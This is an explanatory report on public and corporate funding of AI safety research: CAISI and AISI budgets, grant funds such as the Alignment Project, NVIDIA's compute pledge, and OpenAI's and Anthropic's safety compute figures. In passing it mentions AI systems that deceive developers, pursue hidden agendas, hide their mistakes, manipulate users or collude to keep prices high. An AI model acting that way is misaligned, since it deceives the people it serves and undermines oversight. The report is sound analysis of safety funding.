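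Congress has not approved any of this. It had passed no regular appropriation for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December, and funding for science agencies was still unsettled in November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, almost the same as the president's $729.2 million. If lawmakers restore some of the programmes the president wants to cut without raising that total, they will have to cut something else, and a new increase for AI is an obvious candidate.

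A bill in Congress would provide a much larger sum. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a measure by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise funds for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) has details of the vote). An AI bill from that summer, which Obernolte co-wrote, would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a November article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. It reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The centre's funding would then exceed that of its British counterpart, at least on paper. But an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money later, and Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised.

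Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior science official, told Obernolte at a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. That request may be self-interested, even though a stronger centre would examine OpenAI's own models, because a company that expects regulation anyway may well prefer one competent federal body to many state ones.

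Meanwhile the centre's workload has grown. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI has a part in the pre-release testing that the executive order of June 2026 requires. Only Congress can appropriate money for this work, and until it does, CAISI has to test more models with roughly the budget it had before the order, or borrow people and computers from other agencies.

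### Money that NIST did not use

NIST did not obligate all of its AI money in fiscal 2025, which complicates the case that CAISI simply needs a larger appropriation. The agency had $51.0 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million, about 75 percent. It expected to catch up the following year by obligating $70.0 million, $14.0 million more than its new appropriation, with the difference presumably coming from leftover money.

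Vacancies probably explain part of the gap. NIST had 81 AI posts in 2025 but only the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. These numbers cover all of the agency's AI work, so CAISI may have spent its full budget while other teams underspent. Still, if Congress had given NIST another $13 million for AI in 2025 and nothing else had changed, the money might well have gone unspent. More money would help most if the agency could also hire faster.

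### The European Union and other countries

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. This figure overstates its safety work, because the office also promotes the use of AI and enforces parts of the AI Act that have little to do with severe risks. The EU Code's lead drafters wanted 100 staff for the safety unit alone. In 2025 the European Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating dangerous capabilities. This counts as planned spending, because an invitation to bid comes before any award.

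Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with a pledge of C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. That money was for technologies that make data and AI more trustworthy, including privacy tools, so only some of it counts as safety funding by the standard used for Britain. Australia pledged A$29.9 million in late 2025 for an institute due to open in early 2026.

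Japan and South Korea set up their institutes inside existing public bodies, an agency that promotes information technology in Japan and a large electronics research institute in South Korea. India's institute is a network of universities and technical institutes that carry out projects under the national AI programme. Institutes like these can use a host's staff, offices and computers, so a separate budget line would understate what they have. But a country can also announce an institute, assign it people who were already doing the work and spend almost no new money.

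China's spending is the hardest to estimate, because there is no known public total for what the state spends on AI safety. In 2025 a group of Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing organisations that represents the country in international discussions much as safety institutes represent other countries. Chinese scientists clearly do safety research, many of them at public institutions. But any figure for China built from published budgets would be a guess, and it is better to leave China out of a world total than to count its spending as zero.

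### Research programmes with a safety aim

Governments also pay for safety research outside their institutes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term projects, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to let people use powerful AI in systems such as power grids without having to trust the AI.

Experts first write a mathematical model of the grid and specify precisely what must never happen, such as a blackout in a hospital district. An AI system then proposes a way of running the grid and supplies a proof that, according to the model, the chance of a forbidden event stays below a set limit. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the plan goes ahead only if the proof is valid. A plan with a valid proof could still be dangerous if the model is wrong, for example because the experts forgot that transmission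 lines sag in hot weather. The approach therefore suits engineered systems that people understand well, and it is much harder to see how it would apply to a chatbot giving medical advice.

The £59 million is a planned total for a programme lasting several years. ARIA as a whole spent £152 million in 2025–26 on subjects ranging from robotics to neurotechnology. Its budget for the four years from 2026–27 is £1.2 billion, an average of £300 million a year. That is about twice what it spent in 2025–26, but ARIA does not have to spend the increase on AI safety.

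In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. It planned $20 million of grants, partly funded by private donors, and awarded $10.9 million in its first round. The grants pay academics to design AI systems whose safety they can demonstrate, for example by showing that a robot will detect conditions unlike those in its training.

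The defence agency DARPA has mostly funded work on security and reliability. One of its programmes developed defences against inputs designed to deceive AI, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. The agency also ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software, and awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams in August 2025. This work deals mainly with attackers and faulty software. Research on models that deceive their own developers makes up a much smaller part of what defence agencies have announced.

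NSF's future support is uncertain. For 2027, the president requested $22.8 billion for the science agencies, including NSF, which is 31.3 percent less than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. House appropriators want NSF to prioritise research that serves national security, including work "to advance AI and quantum computing", as quoted in COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). That priority does not protect AI safety research. If NSF's budget shrank while its AI programmes kept their money, safety researchers would be competing for grants with people building better models.

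### Public spending on AI in general

Governments spend far more on AI than on AI safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, estimates that the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI through contracts, grants and similar agreements between 2013 and 2024. Its figures for 2024 alone add up to about $5.9 billion. These totals don't measure safety spending, because they count grants for software that reads X-rays as well as grants for testing whether a model will lie. The health department and NSF each supplied roughly 40 percent of the grant money in 2024, and the Defense Department accounted for 74 percent of contracts and similar agreements.

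The Index does not separate out safety research, so readers cannot use it to calculate safety's share. For scale, CAISI's $10 million for 2026 equals about 0.17 percent of what the government committed to AI in 2024. But CAISI's salaries are neither contracts nor grants, so most of that $10 million would not appear in a total of this kind.

Stanford HAI counts $3.7 billion of public contracts for AI in Europe over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion in Britain. This figure is not directly comparable with the American one, which is more than five times as large. The European figure leaves out grants, which make up more than three-quarters of the American figure, and it counts long-term agreements at their maximum value, even if governments spend less. Stanford HAI presents the two regions separately for these reasons.

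In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research, even though overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of its 2027 defence plans (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). That is about 1,700 times the $27 million it requested for CAISI in the same year. Both figures are requests, and data centres are bound to cost more than a team of testers. Even so, Congress could multiply CAISI's budget by ten with little effect on the government's total spending on AI.

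### What limits public bodies besides money

Pay is the most obvious limit on hiring. NIST's plan for its 34 new posts offers most of the scientists and engineers either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Two of the posts are for senior specialists in offensive hacking, who could earn far more at a frontier developer, especially with company shares included. Doubling the salaries for all 34 posts would cost another $4.9 million, less than a third of the increase that NIST requested, so government pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the size of the budget. NIST expects hiring to be slow, and its plan assumes that a quarter of the new working time will go unfilled in the first year.

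Britain has had more success at recruiting, judging by its 100 technical staff. DSIT says it uses an exchange programme for outside experts and a new team that looks for AI talent for government. People may also accept lower pay for a few years in exchange for interesting work, which an institute with access to unreleased models can offer.

Access to unreleased models is a separate constraint. The British institute gets early access through agreements with the companies, and it says these agreements let it see how the companies develop their models. No British law requires the companies to keep cooperating, so the institute has some reason to avoid embarrassing a developer, which could respond by sending its next model late or not at all. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, which is an advantage if it has enough staff to use it.

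Yearly budgets also make planning harder, particularly in the United States. Congressional leaders presented their agreement on 2026 funding in January, three months into the fiscal year. Gates and Szakal's timeline from June also lists an executive-branch review of NIST's 2026 spending plan. A centre that doesn't know its budget until well into the year will hesitate to hire permanent staff or sign a long contract for computing. Britain's four-year settlement makes planning easier, although a new government could reopen it.

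CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 its director was hired and fired within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials said CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and CNA relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials there. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Critics worry that the White House will soften findings that might hurt American companies.

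The critics may have a point, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. NIST had justified its 2027 funding request by the number of test reports it would publish, so lawmakers may pay for results that they and the public cannot read. Officials can still act on an unpublished test, for example by warning a developer about a flaw. But other laboratories can't check the test or build on it, and much of the case for public funding is that everyone can use the results.

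## How do governments and companies pay for outside research?

Governments and AI developers also pay for safety research by people they do not employ, mostly at universities, non-profits and start-ups. Some of this support is cash, often from a pooled fund, and some is computing time or credits for using AI models. The cash programmes are small. Britain's Alignment Project, one of the largest, has raised about £27 million and typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million. Donors state much higher values for gifts in kind. NVIDIA, for example, valued its October 2026 donation of computing time at $250 million. But these donors have disclosed much less than the cash programmes about who will receive the support.

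### How the Alignment Project chooses projects

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Schmidt Sciences and the British research funders ARIA and UKRI. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's safety institute and several donors and investors had joined, and the fund had gained another £12 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

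The fund supports work on two problems: how to design AI systems that do not try to do dangerous things, and how to stop a system that does try. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives the plan for the first round:

1. Applicants had six weeks to send in an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget.
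2. The institute checked that applicants were eligible. It then judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, new and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.
3. Each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its plan and budget with a "research sponsor", whom the institute assigned.
4. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Each of the fund's partners could also score them by its own criteria.
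5. Winners signed a funding agreement and started work. The institute pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones.

A sponsor who has spent four weeks on a proposal will probably want it to win, so it makes sense for other people to assess it.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those, in eight countries. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, which used only a short form. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results, or more than 100 applications a day. The institute may well have taken longer, since it announced the winners three months after the planned decision date. If it did keep to the week, it would have needed many reviewers to consider each idea carefully.

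Paying in arrears means the institute doesn't fund work that never happens, but it is hard on small organisations. A non-profit with a £450,000 grant over 18 months would have to cover the first month's £25,000 itself, unless the institute agreed to an advance, which it does only in exceptional cases. Paying in arrears also means that the institute's spending lags behind the grants it awards. If the project started on 1 March 2026 and the institute paid for each month's work during the following month, the non-profit would have received £200,000 by the end of November, less than half of its grant.

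The winners work in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it pursues a hidden agenda. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and what changes if a system can deliberately forget.

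At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If the method works, developers might be able to predict what kind of model a training run will produce and steer the run towards a safer one. The project will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, so it could easily advance capability as well as safety.

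### How much each project received

The AI Security Institute's first-round grants probably averaged close to £450,000. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that it awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in that round alone, which would have left little or nothing over. In February 2026, however, the institute described £27 million as the total available and promised another round, which suggested that it was holding some money back and that the average was below £450,000. Whoever updated the website later may simply have reused the fund's total.

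Some of the funding may also be compute. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) listed £5 million of AWS cloud credits as part of the support at launch. If the £27 million includes those credits, the cash comes to £22 million, or about £367,000 per project.

An average also hides a wide range of grant sizes. Thirty grants of £800,000 and thirty of £100,000 would together come to the same £27 million. A grant of £800,000 could support a small team for two years, while £100,000 might pay one researcher for a year.

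Canada's contribution is at the lower end. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR funds four of the projects, giving each C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The four grants total C$660,000 for one year and would total C$1.32 million over two. The C$1 million in the headline is therefore more than CIFAR has firmly promised the teams in grants, though it may include the computing and expert support they also receive.

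These sums are small beside what AI companies spend, but they matter in a field with few funders. The Alignment Project started with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable donor, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. The comparison makes the British fund look a little larger than it was, because Open Philanthropy's figure is for one year and the Alignment Project had no fixed annual budget.

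### What happened to the second round

The second round did not open in the summer of 2026 as planned. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had promised it in February, and the AI Security Institute had told researchers in *Our priority research areas* to expect it. The institute now says on the fund's website, without giving a reason, that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

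The simplest explanation is that the first round used up the money. Staff departures may also have contributed. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and at least two members of the alignment team that ran the fund left in 2026 to start Resolution, a non-profit that will do its own alignment research. The founders do not link their departure to the missing round. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, about three to four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

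The £27 million should therefore count as one round of grants, not a yearly rate of spending. With an annual programme, a team that narrowly missed out could improve its proposal and apply again, and a successful team would have some chance of continuing after its grant ended, but neither can plan on that now.

### Other cash grants

The AI Safety Fund has raised over $10 million from developers and charitable donors since late 2023, a small sum for a fund whose backers include Google and Microsoft. In one round, it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, an average of more than $450,000 each, after receiving over 100 proposals. Much of the work is testing. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. This measures how much the tools add to what people can already do, which testing a model alone would not.

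The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, then took over. It plans to use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Probably less than $5 million remains, since the fund also paid for an earlier group of projects. The Forum chose to run the fund itself instead of looking for another outside manager, which leaves less distance between the companies and the research they pay for.

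Britain's AI Security Institute has also given seed grants for research on protecting society from AI failures and misuse. It chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*, so the grants total at most £4 million. A team at the University of Nottingham is working out how organisations can investigate AI accidents and learn from them. Other teams are studying how AI-generated content could inflame unrest during an emergency, and whether models that recognise places in photographs could reveal where somebody lives.

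The institute had less control over this selection than over the Alignment Project's. Two public research funders ran the review, in which more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. That is a lot of reviewing for £4 million in grants. If each reviewer spent two days at £500 a day, their time would have been worth £150,000, almost 4 percent of the total.

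A separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects (Turner, *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*). The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* requires applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant. The condition is sensible because a grant for work that a university was going to do anyway only frees the university's money for something else. But it is hard to enforce, since every applicant has a reason to claim that the project depends on the grant.

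In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and other funders offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, a young field that studies the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. For example, two trading agents might each pass every safety test alone but still learn to keep prices high together. Some of Britain's seed grants and two of the AI Safety Fund's projects cover similar questions.

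| Source of support | Who pays | Total | Per project | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, donors and investors | Over £27 million | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | 60 |
| CIFAR's part of the Alignment Project | CIFAR, through Canada's AI safety programme | C$1 million | C$165,000 for a year | 4 |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and charitable donors | Over $10 million | About $455,000 on average in one round | 11 in that round |
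| British seed grants | British government | At most £4 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | British government | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | 25 to 100 possible |
| Multi-agent fund | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others | Up to $10 million | – | – |
| NVIDIA's donation | NVIDIA | Compute valued at $250 million over five years | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### NVIDIA's computing time and other gifts in kind

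NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers is nominally about seven times the size of the Alignment Project. NVIDIA values the pledge at $50 million a year but has not published the hourly price of computing it used, which greatly affects how much research the pledge can support. If an hour on one advanced chip costs $2.50, $50 million buys 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips all year. At $5 an hour, it buys half as much.

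The price of computing will also change over the five years. If NVIDIA has promised a dollar value, researchers will get more computing each year as chips improve and hours become cheaper. If it has promised a fixed quantity, that quantity will be worth less in later years than in the first. NVIDIA's announcement could mean either.

NVIDIA has also not named anyone who will decide which researchers get the donated computing time. Most of it is for the wider British safety and security community, and an undisclosed share is for Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London (UCL). The Oxford-led laboratory develops AI that learns and adapts alongside people, and the UCL-led one explores new open-source designs for AI. NVIDIA says the computing time will go only to research on the safety and security of AI agents, but both laboratories' subjects could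 produce more capable systems as well as safer ones, so someone will have to decide which experiments qualify.

NVIDIA will pay for researchers to use computing from British cloud companies that are its partners. When it announced the gift, it had not yet chosen the companies or agreed commercial terms. NVIDIA may get some of the money back, because a cloud company with more customers is likely to buy more of its chips. The research will also include work with two NVIDIA products for running AI agents securely. That work could be useful to everyone, but it also gives NVIDIA free testing and makes researchers familiar with its tools.

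NVIDIA's announcement ends with the legal notice that American listed companies attach to their forecasts. In it, NVIDIA warns that the gift's value, timing and delivery are not guaranteed. The wording is routine and no sign of bad faith, but it means the $250 million is still a pledge and has not been awarded to anyone.

Developers give credits for their own models in much the same way. In October 2026 the British government announced a £100 million laboratory to protect against biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide up to £200 million in model credits for the government's wider biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The same package adds £120 million for the AI Security Institute. At the companies' prices, the credits are worth up to twice the laboratory's cash budget, but they probably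 cost the companies much less to supply. If the laboratory also has to judge whether these models could help somebody make a weapon, it will depend on the companies whose products it is examining.

Some credits are tied to a single product. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people studying the safety of open-weight models. Anyone can download and alter these models, and a researcher who needs to train many versions of one may find the credits as useful as cash.

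### Does company money compromise independence?

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the company's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project as support for ideas that people can pursue outside frontier developers. An obvious worry is that OpenAI could use the gift to pick projects it likes, but the company stated that the money "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process", Business Today reported. Renaissance Philanthropy, another partner in the fund, administers the gift. OpenAI probably joined too late to affect the first round anyway, since applications closed in September 2025 and the institute announced the gift alongside the 60 winners five months later.

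The existing process already gives funders a say, because each may score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic has been a partner since the launch. Suppose a university applies for money to show that one company's safety training fails under pressure. The company might score the proposal low because it knows the method is out of date, or because the results would be embarrassing. Without published scores, outsiders can't tell which it was, or even whether the company scored the proposal. The institute could remove most of this doubt by letting companies comment on proposals without scoring them.

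Bias can also come from sources other than companies. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero won one of its grants. The advisers guide the fund's direction and a separate panel assesses proposals, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. The field is also so small that a fund that excluded every organisation linked to its advisers would lose some of its best applicants. Still, the application guidance has no rule for these cases, and adding one would make the awards easier to trust.

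At least one case suggests that company money does not silence the researchers who receive it. FAR.AI has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Google helped to set up, and it still publicised its findings on manipulation by Google's Gemini. One case is not enough to be sure, particularly as FAR.AI has other funders. A group that got all its money from one developer would risk much more by publishing such findings about that developer.

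Dependence on companies for access to models is harder to avoid than dependence on their money. OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, so the fund could survive without it, but no other donor can replace access to an unreleased model. Resolution expects that some of the most capable models will stay out of general use for long periods, and that developers may refuse to share them with outside groups that have not invested heavily in security. A developer also may not be free to decide alone who gets access. Like the AI Security Institute, researchers who depend on a developer for access have a reason not to embarrass it.

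Resolution's founders chose not to join a developer partly because they may find that alignment is harder than people hope, and they think it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They are raising money for an independent organisation, so they naturally favour independence, but Irving once held the opposite view. When leaving Google DeepMind for the institute in 2023, Irving believed that most worthwhile safety research was better done inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls this "a bad take", because safety teams at AI companies tend to settle on a narrow range of strategies. Irving still thinks some work is easiest inside a company, such as full-scale training experiments and close study of the newest models' inner workings.

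Access therefore matters more for some projects than for others. Bergemann and Morris could probably finish their theory of incentives without developers' cooperation, but researchers need it to study whether an unreleased model hides its mistakes. The Alignment Project can offer credits for using commercial models, which is enough for many experiments but does not let researchers look inside a model or test it before release. A pooled fund could ask companies to contribute internal and pre-release access as well as money, on terms that prevent them from withdrawing the access after a critical result.

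## How much of their own compute and staff do developers give to safety?

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety during one week in July 2026. No other leading developer is known to have published a comparable measurement. In 2023 OpenAI promised safety research 20 percent of the compute it then had, but within a year it dissolved the team that was supposed to use it. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, outsiders have to rely on counts of staff and publications, which are poor substitutes for a measurement of compute.

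### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to research superintelligence alignment, meaning how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team and hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over those four years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites this promise as an early example of a company committing compute to safety.

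The words "to date" fixed the promise at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI has far more compute now, and a promise of a fifth every year would have grown with it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute in H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip. A fifth of the estimate for the end of 2023 is 20,000 chips, and the last column shows how quickly that shrinks as a share of the total.

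| End of year | Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | Estimated compute, in H100s | 20,000 H100s as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,700,000 | 1.2% |

Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and the total in July 2023 was probably lower than at the end of that year. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026, which would reduce the share to about 0.3 percent with six months of the four-year period left. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise and still use more than 99 percent of its compute for other things.

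The promise is also ambiguous. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If its contracts in July 2023 already covered everything it was using at the end of 2024, a fifth would be 80,000 H100s, or 4.7 percent of the total for 2025. "Over four years" could mean a fifth of the chips for the whole period, or a fixed quantity of computing to use up gradually. If that quantity was a fifth of one year's computing, spreading it evenly over four years would give the team only 5,000 H100s at a time. OpenAI could also have left most of it until the fourth year.

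Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team never got close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI is not known to have published figures on the team's use of compute, so outsiders cannot check how far short of the promise it fell.

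OpenAI gives a different account. When it dissolved the team, it said it was moving the members into its other research groups so that safety would be part of all their work. A few months later, in answer to questions from US senators, it described the promise as at least 20 percent of its computing resources over several years, and said this had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

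This version drops the words "to date" from the original, so the promised fifth grows as OpenAI's total compute grows. But it is much easier to fulfil, because many more activities count. Suppose half of OpenAI's compute serves customers, and a tenth of that half runs filters that check conversations for dangerous requests. The filters would use 5 percent of all compute, a quarter of the promised amount, without anyone doing any research on superintelligence.

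The available evidence suggests that OpenAI gave the team far less than most people understood it to have promised. Outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the broader version of the promise. The original promise also set no yearly minimum, so even if the team had received almost nothing in its first ten months, it could not have proved that OpenAI had broken the promise.

### What Anthropic measured

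Unlike OpenAI's pledge, Anthropic's figure is for compute the company has already used. Anthropic published it in September 2026 as part of a set of measurements meant to show the public how fast AI is developing. The others cover how much of the company's research Claude does and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. This included alignment, evaluation and interpretability, which is the study of a model's inner workings. The total leaves out compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute was lower. If research and development took half of all compute that week, that share would have been 3 percent.

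The 6 percent also reflects Anthropic's rule that work serving safety and capability equally counts as capability. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, with 6 going to work that mainly serves safety, 4 to work that serves both equally and 90 to capability. Under Anthropic's rule, safety's share is 6 percent. Splitting the shared work evenly would make it 8 percent, and counting all of it as safety would make it 10 percent. Anthropic called its figures conservative for this reason, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

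The rule is conservative about evenly balanced work, but less clearly so about work that leans one way. A project that is 60 percent about safety and 40 percent about capability would presumably count entirely as safety. If all 6 units in the example were like that, only 3.6 would be for safety. Projects that lean slightly towards capability would cause the opposite error, and there may well be more of them. Anthropic could resolve this by labelling mixed work separately and publishing how much compute that work used.

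A single week's figure also can't show how much safety's share of compute varies. A safety team might use 6 units of compute every week while the rest of the company used 94 during a large training run and 54 between runs. Safety's share would then rise from 6 percent to 10 percent when the run ended. Anthropic may have few weeks between large training runs, since it has told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

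Soni reports that Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these from inside the company. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for such a slowdown and wants to use the extra time for safety research.

### What does the 12 percent mean?

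Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and press accounts differ on what it measures. Soni, Infobae, The Indian Express and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

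The first reading is almost certainly right. Anthropic called both figures conservative, and its rule for mixed work explains why a safety share might be too low. That rule has nothing to do with how much research AI carries out, so EconoTimes' version doesn't fit. Bloomberg's wording leaves out the alignment and interpretability research that Anthropic also counted. It is also too broad, because the figures cover only compute for research and development.

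The two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most half of all research compute. If it had used exactly half, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would account for the full 6 percent, and none of the remaining compute would have gone to safety. If it used a quarter, it would contribute 3 of the 6 percentage points, and the other 3 would come from the remaining three-quarters, where safety's share would be only 4 percent.

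This does not show that Anthropic hands safety research to Claude and keeps capability research for people. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Infobae notes. If people still run the largest training runs, those runs would lower safety's share of the research that people lead, regardless of what Claude was doing.

### What 6 percent costs

Anthropic's form S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, makes it possible to estimate the cost of this research. US law requires this registration statement before a company sells shares to the public. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute that quarter. Dividing the revenue by 2.08 gives about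 $5.56 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure.

First-half spending was $8.95 billion, so spending was about $3.39 billion in the first quarter and 64 percent higher in the second. The half-year total was already more than the $7.3 billion Anthropic spent in all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the $5.56 billion spent on compute in the first half, and free access to Claude at most another 7 percent. That leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. Gan's figure of at least 73 percent is higher because it also includes free users.

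Even 66 percent may be too high for research alone, because internal use could include work such as a sales team asking Claude to write emails. The table therefore starts from 50 percent. It also shows the results if safety's share over the quarter was a little lower or higher than in the sample week.

| Research's share of compute spending | Research compute in the quarter | Safety at 4% | Safety at 6% | Safety at 8% |
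| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $2.78 billion | $111 million | $167 million | $222 million |
| 66% | $3.67 billion | $147 million | $220 million | $294 million |
| 73% | $4.06 billion | $162 million | $244 million | $325 million |

At the measured 6 percent, safety research used between $167 million and $244 million of compute in the quarter. The biggest assumption is that the share measured in one week, which began 13 days after the quarter ended, applies to the whole quarter. If the true share was 4 percent, the lowest estimate falls to $111 million.

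The calculation also assumes that the split between customers and research in the second quarter matched the average for the half, and that an hour of computing costs the same whoever uses it. If safety researchers mostly get older, cheaper chips, all the estimates are too high. The spending total also includes infrastructure, which might not divide between safety and capability in the same way as compute.

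None of these estimates includes salaries. Even so, $167 million for one quarter is about twice the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded public body in the field.

Safety research may cost Anthropic more than the price of the compute it uses. The company says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it could have sold some of what its safety researchers used. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or $6.84 in revenue for each dollar spent. At that rate, $167 million of compute would have brought in about $1.1 billion. The real loss is probably much smaller, because additional customers are unlikely to pay as much as the average one, but it might still make it harder for safety teams to get compute.

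In a draft of the filing that Reuters reviewed in September, the company acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, The Indian Express reported. The company also described the returns on safety investment as unclear and did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. That arrangement doesn't guarantee safety research a minimum share.

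### Why the share and the amount both matter

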